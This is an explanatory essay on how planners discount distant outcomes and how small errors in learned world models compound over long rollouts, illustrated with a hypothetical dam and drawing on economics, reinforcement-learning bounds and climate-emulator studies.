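Stern and Nordhaus can't both be right about the discount rate, and a planner may be unable to tell which of them is closer. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that the planner should average the weights the two rates give to future outcomes, rather than the rates themselves.

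Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal chances, and never changes. An outcome 50 years away then has a weight of 60.8% at the lower rate and 3.4% at the higher one. The average weight is 32.1%, equivalent to a single rate of 2.3%. After 200 years the weights are 13.7% and practically zero, and their average of 6.8% is equivalent to a rate of 1.35%. Discounting at 4%, the average of the two rates, would give a weight of only 0.04%. The effective rate falls towards 1% over long spans because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average weight.

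Weitzman's result depends on the discount rate staying at one value. If a coin toss reset the rate to 1% or 7% each year, the effective rate would be 3.9% at every distance. Freeman and Groom looked for evidence of persistence in British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. Only the possibility that the economy might settle into a different long-term pattern of growth had a larger effect, lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century, with little decline after that. Weitzman's effect therefore appears in the data, but it is much smaller than when the rate is fixed permanently at either 1% or 7%.

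Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out in 2004 that the same reasoning seems to work in reverse, using what a dollar invested now will be worth later instead of what a future dollar is worth now. After 50 years, the invested dollar has grown to $1.64 or $29.46, depending on the interest rate. The average, $15.55, corresponds to a rate of 5.6%, and over 200 years the rate rises to 6.6%. The same uncertainty thus appears to justify a rate that rises towards its highest possible value.

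Gollier and Weitzman resolved this puzzle in a joint 2010 paper. Both calculations average sums of money across possible worlds as if a dollar did equal good in each. The two methods agree once the planner weights each world by how much an extra dollar is worth to the people in it. If the uncertainty about returns is persistent, the discount rate is then lower for outcomes further in the future.

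### What experts recommend and governments use

In a survey published in 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a discount rate for climate projects, and their answers averaged about 4%. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, surveyed over 200 experts on discounting. The experts' median long-term risk-free rate was 2%, a figure more than three-quarters of them found acceptable. For pure time preference, their most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%. Most recommended a rate that differed from the one their own answers implied under the Ramsey rule. In a 2023 follow-up survey of philosophers, the same team found that the philosophers and economists supported similar climate policies for different reasons.

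Freeman and Groom ran another survey for the Treasury and again found support for a discount rate near 2%, and for lower rates for outcomes further in the future. These findings are less independent than they look, because both researchers worked on all three of these later surveys and on the official review.

The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that British ministers responded to that review by cutting the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, accepting 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promising to revisit the rate every five years. Under the old schedule, the rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% and then 2.25% for the same periods, with no standard rate beyond year 125.

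The United States has moved the other way. In 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guide to judging regulations. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the revision replaced the old rates of 3% and 7% with a default of 2% that declined to 1.1% for the most distant effects. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) rescinded the revised circular for federal programmes and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7%. For water projects, PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) gives a separate rate of 3.25% for the year to 30 September 2026, up from 3%.

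Applied to the same dam, these rates give:

| Rule | Rate | Weight left at year 50 | Value of the dam's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations, 2023 version (withdrawn) | 2% | 37% | 381 |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommended | 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | 25% | 316 |
| US regulations, lower rate | 3% | 23% | 313 |
| US water projects, to September 2026 | 3.25% | 20% | 299 |
| UK, before the change | 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | 20% | 289 |
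| US regulations, higher rate | 7% | 3% | 171 |

Raising the water-project rate from 3% to 3.25% is enough to turn this dam from a good investment into a bad one. A planner that reported only "build" or "don't build" would hide this. Freeman and Groom recommend also reporting undiscounted yearly costs and benefits for projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

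### Lives, rights and irreversible losses

All of these are rates for money, but γ discounts everything in the dam planner's score at the same rate, including drownings. The wealth term makes sense for electricity, because richer people gain less from a slightly lower bill. But a person who drowns in 2075 loses as much as a person who drowns today, however rich her neighbours are.

Britain's former guidance handled this by discounting health at 1.5%, which is the standard 3.5% minus the 2% for wealth. Freeman and Groom instead recommend converting health into money at a value that rises with income, then discounting it like everything else. A planner could do this by increasing the points for a death over time and leaving γ unchanged. At a flat 3%, 100 deaths in year 50 count as 23 deaths today. If the value of preventing a death rises by 1.5% a year, they count as 48, and if it rises by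 2%, they count as 61. A planner that uses the 3% rate but leaves out the rising value gives those deaths less than half the weight they would have under Freeman and Groom's method.

Investment returns also matter less directly for deaths than for money. If a fund could pay for a flood-warning system in 2070 that would save more people than the dam, that is a reason against building the dam, but the fund can't compensate anyone who has already drowned.

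Rights fit the formula even less well. If the farmers upstream have a right not to lose their land without consent, many philosophers would say that the right limits what the planner may do, regardless of the total score. If the planner instead assigns the violation a penalty of 50 points and discounts it at 7% a year, the penalty for seizing the land in year 40 is only 3.3 points. The planner could then make almost any seizure look acceptable by scheduling it late enough. A designer who treats rights as limits should have the planner reject every plan that violates one, at any date, before adding up scores.

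An irreversible loss does damage every year, and avoiding that damage may become more valuable over time. Suppose the reservoir destroys a gorge and its only species of fish, a loss worth 1 point next year and in every year after that. At a 3% discount rate, the total is 1/0.03, or about 33 points. Freeman and Groom suggest the value of natural habitats should by default rise as fast as income. If income grows 1.5% a year, the total doubles to 1/(0.03 − 0.015), or about 67 points. For things that no amount of other consumption can replace, they recommend setting a separate price, as the Treasury does for carbon.

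They also recommend treating extinction as a question of *real options*, a method that puts a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose building the dam is worth 100 points but has an even chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Its expected value is 25, so a planner that compares building now with never building will build. If ten years of study would reveal whether the loss will happen, the planner could wait and build only if it won't. That plan has an expected value of 50 points in ten years, or 37 today at a 3% discount rate. Waiting is therefore better than building now, but the planner can choose it only if "study the river first" is on its list of actions.

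## How do small errors in a world model grow over many steps?

The discount factor determines how much the dam's fortieth year counts, but it doesn't make the prediction for that year more accurate. That prediction comes at the end of a chain of 480 monthly steps.

Engineers usually train a world model under easier conditions than it faces in a rollout. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for small drones. The model learns from recorded pairs of states, so during training every input is a real state and it predicts only one step ahead. In a rollout, only the starting state is real. Every later input is the model's own prediction, which includes the errors made so far.

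### The basic bound

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps. Suppose the model's one-step error, its error when it starts from a correct state, is never more than ε. Suppose also that if two starting states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them are at most L·d apart. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, prove this by considering what the model would have predicted from the true state. That prediction is within ε of the true next state. It is also within L·eₖ of the rollout's prediction, because the two inputs were eₖ apart.

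If the rollout starts from a correct state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After H steps, the sum is

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε when L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound looks like this:

| L | After 50 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.1 | about 1 trillion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

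The one-step error is the same in every row. An L of 1.05 per month doubles errors every fourteen months, which is fast for a valley. If errors doubled only once a decade, L would be about 1.006 and the bound after 600 months would be 54, still nine times the bound for L = 1.

### What makes errors grow or shrink

Feedback in the valley determines whether an error grows. If the model overestimates how many people move in during the dam's first year, the extra people bring shops and a better road in the model, which attract still more people, and the error grows. An error in the water level tends to disappear. If the model has too much water in the reservoir in March, more also runs over the spillway, and the next big flood fills the reservoir in both the model and reality. An error in the amount of silt stays about the same size (L is close to 1), because a tonne that the model misses this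 year is still missing in year fifty.

A single L does not capture these differences. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) studies agents that plan with a graph of linked steps, and shows that a small error in a strongly amplifying part of the graph can do more damage than the largest visible error. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 0.12 after fifty steps, while an error of 0.05 that shrinks by 10% per step falls to 0.0003.

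Links between parts of a system can also turn damping into growth. Song and Cai study worlds made of connected parts, in which the model has to predict both the state of each part and the connections themselves. In the dam's valley, the parts might be towns and farms, and the connections the canals between them. Let a be the factor by which errors about the parts carry over to the next step, and d the same factor for errors about the connections. Let b and c be the rates at which each kind of error feeds the other. The combined growth factor is then

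ρ = ½[(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

With a and d both at 0.95, each kind of error would die out by itself. But if b and c are even 0.1, ρ is 1.05 and the errors can grow, because a wrong town size leads to a wrong canal, which leads to a wrong town size. The bound after fifty steps is then 2.1, compared with 0.18 if b and c were zero.

Errors can also grow through the planner's policy, because a wrong state can trigger a wrong action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound in which the growth factor becomes L(1 + L_π), where L_π measures how strongly the policy's actions change with the state. The bound holds only if γ times this factor is below 1. With a discount rate of 3% a year, or γ = 0.9975 per month, and L = 1, L_π would have to stay below 0.0025, so the policy could hardly react to anything. This is a limit of the proof more than of real policies, because the formula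 allows only for reactions that make errors worse. Real reactions can also reduce errors. For example, opening the sluices whenever the reservoir looks too full brings a wrong water level back towards the right one.

### From wrong states to wrong values

The planner compares plans by their total scores. Song and Cai also bound the error in that total, for learned world models in general and not only for networks. Suppose L is 1, there is no discounting, and a state error of 1 changes a month's score by at most 1 point. The error at step k is then at most kε, and adding these errors over H steps gives a bound of εH(H − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 12 points after 50 months and about 1,800 after 600. If no month can score more than 1 point, the dam's total over 600 months can't exceed 600. The bound passes the highest possible total after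 about 200 months, so it gives no information for longer horizons.

Discounting limits the effect of growing model errors only if γL is below 1, where γ is the discount factor and L is the factor by which errors grow at each step. Errors that double every decade grow by about 7% a year, so a discount rate of 3% a year is too low to offset their growth.

These bounds treat the next state as a single point, whereas the dam planner's model gives a probability for each possible state. The *simulation lemma*, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, covers that case. It measures the model's one-step error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any event. Call this τ. If every step scores between 0 and 1, and the model gets the scores themselves right, the lemma says that the error in the value of any policy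 is at most

γτ/(1 − γ)²

The proof compares each state's value in the model with its value in reality. Take γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, and let D be the largest error in the value of any state. In the next step, the model may put 1% of the probability on the wrong states. State values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points, so this adds at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 points of error. The model's value for the next state may also be wrong by up to D, which adds at most 0.99·D. So D ≤ 0.99 + 0.99·D, and D is at most 99.

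An error bound of 99 points out of a possible 100 guarantees almost nothing, because someone with no model could guess 50 for every plan and never be wrong by more than 50.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts some errors twice. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step, so after more than 100 steps the model would have misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least 99% of it survives each step, which leaves at least 37% after 100 steps. Their bound is

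1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ))

or about 49.7 points in this example, barely better than guessing 50.

No better guarantee is possible from τ alone, because Lobel and Parr give a case that reaches the bound exactly. For example, suppose the dam's wall never fails and earns 1 point every month, but the model gives it a 1% chance of collapsing each month, after which it earns nothing. The dam is worth 100 points, but the model's estimate is 50.3. The error works like extra discounting, since the model multiplies the weight of each further month by 0.99 × 0.99 instead of 0.99.

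The example also shows that an error of 1% per month isn't small, since it gives a permanent wall a predicted average life of 100 months. Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed horizon without discounting allows an error of up to 500 points out of 600 over the dam's full life. Guaranteeing an error of no more than about 29 points would require the model to misplace at most 1/6,000 of the probability each month.

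### A worst case is not a forecast

These formulas give the worst-case error, and actual errors are often much smaller. The worst case occurs when every mistake is in the same direction and the system amplifies each one as much as possible. If L is 1 and the monthly mistakes are independent, each 0.01 up or down at random, they mostly cancel. After 600 months the typical error is about 0.01 × √600, or 0.24, compared with a worst case of 6.

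A larger bound doesn't reliably mean a larger error. In Song and Cai's experiments, networks in which every part connects to every other had by far the largest estimated amplification factor, about 225, yet none of the rollouts counted in the comparison diverged. For networks with a few heavily connected hubs, the factor was about 24, but rollouts diverged under all three random seeds.

A planner also can't calculate the bound without knowing the one-step error, which is hard to measure. *Memphis* (2026) builds a simulated task for AI agents from a model's attempt at the same task in the real world. It proves a version of the simulation lemma that uses the entire history instead of a single state, but it doesn't estimate the one-step errors, so readers can't use its bound to calculate how far off a simulated score might be.

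### What a one-step test can miss

If an engineer measures the one-step error by checking the model's predictions against records of real dams, the measurement covers only the conditions in those records. *Memphis* calls the error in situations that nobody observed *coverage error*, and separates it from bias, which is the world model's departure from the facts it was given. More checks against the known facts can reveal bias but not coverage error.

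A long rollout is likely to reach such situations. Fifty years from now, the valley may have more people, hotter summers and emptier aquifers than any valley in the records. Compounding error can also lead the rollout to states that never occur in reality, such as a reservoir that holds more silt than the river could have carried. The measured ε does not cover the model's error in either case.

The model may also leave out a variable whose effect takes years to show. Rao and colleagues note that a new payload, a replaced propeller or a worn motor can significantly change how a drone responds. For the dam, suppose silt fills another 0.1% of the reservoir each month and the model ignores it. If rainfall makes the monthly water level vary by 10%, the missing 0.1% would be hard to detect in a one-step test. But the error has the same sign every month, so it adds up, and by month 600 silt has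 filled 60% of the reservoir.

### Plans that exploit the model

So far the plan has been fixed, but a planner also uses the model to choose the plan. The best plan may look worse than it is by the full size of the error, while another looks better than it is by the same amount. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing the best policy in the wrong model can therefore be up to twice the bound for a fixed policy, or 99.5 points out of 100 in the example above.

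*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a planner that simulates every candidate to the end and scores only the final state. After H steps, the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the final state is at most Hτ, and it can never exceed 1. At τ = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps. From then on, the bound doesn't rule out that the two distributions have no overlap for any candidate.

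A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan's value, even if the model is right on average. Suppose two designs for the dam are each worth 100 points, and the model's estimate for each is 20 points too high or too low, independently and with equal chances, so its estimates are right on average. The planner picks the design with the higher estimate, which is 120 unless both estimates are too low. Both are too low a quarter of the time, so the average estimate for the chosen design is ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 80 = 110, which is 10 points too high.

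The overestimate grows with the number of plans. With ten equally good designs, the chosen one almost always has an estimate of 120. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the highest-rated of ten designs is overrated by about 31 points on average, and the highest-rated of a thousand by about 65. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Overrating an option leads to worse decisions when the model estimates some options more accurately than others. Suppose a solar plant is worth 110 points and the model estimates it correctly, while a dam is worth 100 and the model's estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. Half the time the estimate for the dam is 120, so the planner builds it and gets 10 points less than the solar plant would have provided.

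*Model exploitation* adds to the problem, because searching for high scores leads a planner to the situations the model gets wrong. Suppose the model learned only from dams whose operators flushed out the silt every year. With no data on dams that went without flushing, it may predict that skipping it saves water and does no harm. A planner that searches thousands of sluice policies will probably find one that skips flushing and rank it near the top. In *Memphis*'s version of the simulation lemma, each error counts in proportion to how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. An ordinary operator might skip flushing once in fifty years, so the error would hardly affect the dam's estimated value, but under the planner's policy it affects the estimate over the dam's whole life.

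### When errors fade

Some processes correct errors without help from the planner. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) studied a program that monitors a system it can't fully observe, such as freeway traffic. The program keeps a probability for every possible state, but a large system has too many states to track exactly. It therefore simplifies the probabilities after every step, which adds a small error each time. Boyen and Koller asked whether these errors eventually make the probabilities useless.

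They proved that the errors stay bounded if the process *mixes*, meaning that it gradually forgets where it started. To measure this, take two starting states and compare the probabilities of what comes next. The mixing rate m is the share of probability on which the two predictions agree, for whichever pair of starting states agrees least. (Boyen and Koller write γ for this rate, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

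Suppose the river's flow is either high or low. The chance of high flow next month is 80% after a month of high flow and 30% after a month of low flow. In both predictions, the chance of high flow is at least 30% and the chance of low flow is at least 20%, so m is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Boyen and Koller showed that each step of the process shrinks the distance between the true and the approximate beliefs by a factor of at least 1 − m. They measured distance by relative entropy, which observations don't increase on average. If every simplification adds at most ε, the expected error is at most

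ε + (1 − m)ε + (1 − m)²ε + … = ε/m

no matter how long the program runs. In the river example, that is 2ε. The bound is on the average error, so an unlikely run of observations can still throw the beliefs off badly, but mixing then brings them back.

The dam planner has a harder problem than the program Boyen and Koller consider, which knows the correct transition probabilities and receives new observations at every step. The planner has an imperfect model and can't observe the future. Mixing still limits its error. If the model's transition probabilities are wrong by a total variation of at most τ, similar reasoning shows that the predicted distribution stays within τ/m of the true one. With τ = 0.01 and m = 0.5, this bound is 2%, however many steps ahead the planner predicts. At γ = 0.99, the error in a policy's value is then at most 2 points out of 100, compared with 49.7 from Lobel and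 Parr's bound.

The two results don't conflict, because m is zero in Lobel and Parr's example. Each wall stays as it started, either sound or collapsed, so the effect of the starting state never fades.

Large systems can also mix very slowly. Boyen and Koller imagine many independent switches, each with a small chance of flipping at every step. If that chance is 1%, each switch has a mixing rate of 2%. But twenty switches taken together have a rate of at most about 10⁻¹⁴, because two opposite settings of all the switches lead to almost entirely different next states. The rate is 2% again if the approximate beliefs treat the switches as independent.

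When the parts influence one another, the guarantee weakens again. If each part has a mixing rate of at least m, depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, Boyen and Koller's rate for the whole system is (m/r)^q. With m = 0.5 and r = 2, this is about 6% for q = 2 but only 0.1% for q = 5. An error about something that affects many parts of the valley, such as the price of electricity, is therefore likely to have effects long after the price has recovered.

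Another drawback of mixing is that it erases the effects of the planner's decisions. If a valley's state stopped depending on its past within a few years, it would also stop depending on whether anyone had built a dam. The decision matters in year 40 only because some of its effects persist, and errors about those effects can persist too.

### Losing the path but keeping the pattern

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that three simple equations, a simplified model of air rising and sinking as it is heated from below, can produce motion that can't be predicted far ahead. Mathematicians call such a system *chaotic* because small differences grow so quickly. At Lorenz's standard settings, the distance between two runs that start almost identically grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time, so a difference of one millionth reaches 1 after about fifteen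 units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by fewer than eight units.

The system stays within a limited region, so the distance can't keep growing as the bound for L above 1 would allow. Its path loops around two centres and switches between them at irregular times. Two runs that start a millionth apart will soon differ in which centre they are circling at a given time, but over a long period both spend about half their time around each. The model can therefore still predict the long-run distribution after it can no longer predict the trajectory. Similarly, forecasters can say how much rain usually falls in a given month, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day of that month next year.

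The planner can estimate much of the dam's score from the distribution of floods alone. If a dangerous flood has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 64%. The planner can use that to decide how high to build the wall without knowing when a flood will come.

An error in the equations is more serious than an error in the starting point, because it can change the distribution too. If one of Lorenz's settings is 20 instead of 28, the path eventually stops switching and settles at a single point. If the model puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1% instead of 2%, the predicted chance of at least one flood in fifty years falls from 64% to 39%, and noticing the mistake would take decades of river records.

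Other parts of the dam's future have no long-run distribution that a planner could use in place of exact predictions. The valley may get only one new water law in fifty years. If that law ends the dam's right to store water in year 12, but the model predicted it for year 45, the plan will count on 33 years of storage that the dam won't have.

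## What happens when learned models are run over long periods?

The bounds on compounding error allow anything from an error that levels off to one that grows without limit. To find out which happens in practice, researchers start a learned model from a recorded situation, feed it the actions taken from then on, and compare its rollout with the rest of the recording.

### Robots and video

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports such a test for self-driving cars. Over 512 recorded stretches of driving, the world model's average error in predicting the reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. This is about a 4.3-fold increase, a little less than the fivefold increase that would result if every step added the same error. Five steps are too few to show whether the growth later slows or speeds up.

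Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compared four kinds of world model over longer rollouts. Their tests included Atari games and simple physical scenes, such as a rolling cylinder or a spinning top. The physical scenes involve no chance, and the models received every variable that affects what happens next, so any error came from the model itself. After ten real steps, each model predicted 90 more from its own output. Here are the mean squared errors on three of the tests, which use different units, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

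| Model | Steady rotation | Spinning top | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoSim, which learns rates of change | 0.00000013 | 0.63 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion Forcing, which removes noise from a sequence | 0.0012 | 2.3 | 333 |
| Transformer, the design behind language models | 0.023 | 64 | 546 |
| DreamerV3, a recurrent network | 0.084 | 342 | 1,095 |

MoSim did best where smooth physical laws govern the motion and worst on Pong, probably because things change abruptly in that game. Li and colleagues found that MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, while the errors of the other three models changed much less. MoSim computes each state only from the one before it, which leaves little chance to correct errors.

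Li and colleagues suggest that the other models gradually lose information about the starting state and predict from what they have learned about the scene in general. If that's right, a model's error can stay flat even when the model no longer tracks the real object. Predicting average rainfall for every month of the next fifty years also gives an error that doesn't grow. On the spinning top, the error even shrank over time, probably because friction eventually stops the top, and a stationary top is easy to predict.

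A rollout can also look steady because the model has left out a cause. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues studied a published DreamerV3 model of a two-legged walker in a physics simulator in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026). They set floor friction at 13 values from 0.1 to 1.7 and ran the model for 64 steps, about 1.6 seconds. In the simulator, the walker's gait collapsed on slippery floors, and its reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1.

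Schäfer and colleagues measured how much each new state differed from where the body would be if it kept its current velocity. In the physics simulator, this difference grew as the floor became more slippery, but in the world model's rollouts it stayed the same at every level of friction, within the margin of error. They conclude that the model continues a familiar pattern of movement without representing the forces that produce it.

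The evidence comes from one body and one family of models. The model also received only five real observations, less than one stride, before it began predicting, and these may not have revealed how slippery the floor was. Still, the length of the test clearly mattered. Slipping takes several footfalls to build up, so friction made no difference over 16 steps in either the simulator or the model. A test that short would have missed the fault, just as a one-month test would miss the dam's silt.

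Other errors arise because a model has trained only on real inputs and never on its own mistakes. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for robot arms. They trained the same design in three ways and had each version predict 100 steps, as 20 chained predictions of five steps each, on ten recordings held back from training. They turned the predictions into images and scored them against the recorded video in decibels, where a score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error.

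The version that trained only on real inputs scored 15.5 decibels at the last step. Feeding the model its own predictions during training raised the score to 23.8. Correcting every prediction in each training sequence, instead of only the last, raised it to 25.2, which corresponds to about a ninth of the first version's squared error. In the example videos, all three versions looked similar at first, but the one-step version began to drift around step 50. By step 100, several of its pictures were badly corrupted. The gain for the robots was smaller, with policies that learned from the three models' rollouts succeeding 61%, 68% and 71% of the time.

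Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained their model to tolerate its own errors by adding a little noise to its inputs. Over 192 steps, or 19 seconds, its accuracy averaged 25.8 decibels across seven tasks, against 20.8 for the best of four other models. In the other models' rollouts, robot arms drifted out of position, objects moved wrongly and small details disappeared. Wang and colleagues' model also produced stable video for more than ten minutes, but stability is easier to maintain than accuracy, and the accuracy figures cover only the 19 seconds.

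For planning, ranking the options correctly matters more than predicting accurate pictures. Wang and colleagues scored robot policies inside the model and on real robots, and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 between the two sets of scores across four tasks. In three of the four, the policies tended to do slightly better in the model than in reality. These results are encouraging, but the policies had learned from real data, so the test doesn't cover model exploitation.

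### A best guess contains no floods

Even a perfect model would make some error in tests like these, because what happens next usually depends partly on chance. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) works out how the error due to chance grows when a model has learned only the average next state.

Suppose 90% of a river's departure from its normal flow carries over from one month to the next, and random weather adds a disturbance with a variance of 1. A model that has learned this rule perfectly predicts that next month's departure will be 90% of this month's. Its expected squared error is 1 after one month, 1 + 0.81 after two, and 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, in the long run. When the model is run forward on its own predictions, the predicted flow settles at the normal level, so the model never predicts another flood.

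The same model can instead draw a random disturbance at every step. The expected squared error is then twice as large, because the random weather in the rollout differs from the real weather. But floods now occur in the rollout as often as on the real river, and in the same sizes, so this version is better for deciding how high to build the dam's wall.

### Decades of simulated weather

Climate researchers face the same problem and judge long runs by their statistics. Most AI climate models are trained to forecast a few days ahead, according to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), but they need to get averages and extremes right over years or decades.

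ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a climate *emulator*, a learned model that stands in for a slower, physics-based one (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024). It predicts the global atmosphere six hours at a time. One version was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, to predict only two steps, or twelve hours, ahead. Watt-Meyer and colleagues then ran it from 1940 to 2020, about 118,000 steps. It closely followed the yearly changes in global temperature, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

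ACE2 was trained on most of those years, but it did about as well on 2001–2010, which Watt-Meyer and colleagues had held back from training. Average temperature, rain and wind stayed close to the record. ACE2 also closely reproduced how rainfall shifts during El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Tropical cyclones formed in the right regions, though about 28% more often than in ERA5. ACE2 did worse on the winds high above the equator, which switch direction at fairly regular intervals in reality but switched irregularly and with the wrong period in the model.

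In another test, Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated years, almost 1.5 million steps, repeating an average year's sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. The seasonal cycle stayed the same size and the moisture in the air didn't drift. An earlier version of ACE had shown unrealistic swings in the seasonal cycle within 100 years.

ACE2 is less impressive at short-term weather forecasting. Five days ahead, its temperature forecasts lagged a leading conventional model by about half a day and GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, by about a day more. Preliminary work with a different network design improved the weather forecasts significantly but not the long-term averages. Long-term accuracy also varied between training runs. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four versions on the output of a physics-based model, and one reproduced the 81 years much less well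 than the others. An engineer who chose a world model by its short-term accuracy alone could easily pick one that performs poorly over decades.

NeuralGCM, from Google, combines conventional equations for air flow with learned components. Watt-Meyer and colleagues note that about a third of its runs became unstable before reaching 30 years. Newer versions have completed longer runs. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models, including successors of both NeuralGCM and ACE2, over the 46 years from late 1978 to 2024. Nearly all were trained only on years up to 2014, so the last ten years were outside their training data.

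The learned models' average temperatures, humidity and winds were usually closer to ERA5 than those of a conventional climate model. The comparison is biased in their favour because they were trained on ERA5, but it shows that models trained on short steps can reproduce decades of climate. Their errors tended to be larger in the last ten years, when most of the models ran too cool.

### Climates warmer than the record

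Most of the models in the comparison underestimated warming to some degree, even in the years they were trained on. The successor of ACE2 had particular trouble. Part of the difficulty is that the models were not allowed to use carbon dioxide as an input. Henn and colleagues explain that carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a model can use it as a clock and learn when each big El Niño occurred, instead of learning how the atmosphere works.

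Including carbon dioxide creates a different problem. In one experiment, Watt-Meyer and colleagues held it at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as it had historically. ACE2 then simulated much less warming near the ground, especially over land in the far north, although physical studies indicate that the warmer sea and shrinking ice should have caused most of the warming. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature had risen together throughout the training period, which made their effects hard to separate from the data.

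*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its model, M-ACE2S, is trained with some variables hidden, so it has to predict each one from the others and can't rely on a single input. This made training more stable and improved forecasts. When the developers also removed the global average from the data, the model did better on climates outside its training record.

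Henn and colleagues also tested the eight models on seas 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. The models' predictions diverged, and no observations of such a world exist to show which is closest, only estimates from physics-based models. Watt-Meyer and colleagues don't expect ACE2 to handle a doubling of carbon dioxide properly. The review mentioned above concludes that reproducing the historical climate is a necessary but not sufficient test of a model.

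Emulators can accurately simulate a new climate that resembles their training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested ocean emulators over 100 simulated years, using the climate of the mid-Holocene, roughly 6,000 years ago. The emulators reproduced both the change in average conditions and the variability. The test was deliberately mild, though, with conditions inside the range of the training data. If warming continues, conditions during much of the dam's fifty-year life will fall outside that range.

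### Why simulated weather stays on course

Watt-Meyer and colleagues gave ACE2 the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide at every step of its run from 1940 to 2020, so the run was not a forecast made in 1940. The models in Henn and colleagues' comparison also received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The sea changes slowly and strongly affects what weather is typical, so this information repeatedly moves wrong predictions back towards realistic ones. The equivalent for the dam would be to give the world model the true population, electricity price and water law every month for fifty years and have it predict only the water level.

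The atmosphere's own past, by contrast, soon stops mattering. NVIDIA's cBottle, one of the eight models, generates each snapshot of the weather directly from the sea temperatures and a few other inputs, rather than from its previous prediction. Generating the snapshots independently makes the monthly averages too similar to one another, because real weather persists from day to day, so its developers linked the random noise behind successive snapshots. With that change, cBottle could be included in a 46-year comparison without any memory longer than a few days. This method wouldn't work for the dam's reservoir, because silt accumulates.

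Building physical laws into the model also helps. ACE2 conserves the mass of dry air and the moisture in the atmosphere exactly, which rules out slow leaks that could add up over 118,000 steps. It has no such constraint for energy.

The same physical laws also apply in every place and year, so each observation is another example of them. ACE2's ERA5 training data cover 67 years at four snapshots a day, or about 98,000 global snapshots with almost 65,000 grid cells each. The seasons repeat every year and El Niño returns every few years, so the record contains many examples of the patterns the model has to reproduce. Researchers can also use the record to compare candidate models over long periods. Watt-Meyer and colleagues chose the versions of ACE2 that did best in runs from 1940 to 2000, so its stability is partly the result of selection.

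### Predicting how people respond

Models of social consequences have far shorter horizons. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict what follows from a move in a conversation, such as an offer in a negotiation. The model lists up to four kinds of reply, gives each a probability, and estimates the results both immediately after the reply and at the end of the conversation.

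One example shows why it helps to predict several replies. A buyer would accept a price of $90 with a probability of 60% and $80 with a probability of 90%, so the expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower one. A seller who considered only the most likely reply, which is "yes" in both cases, would choose $90.

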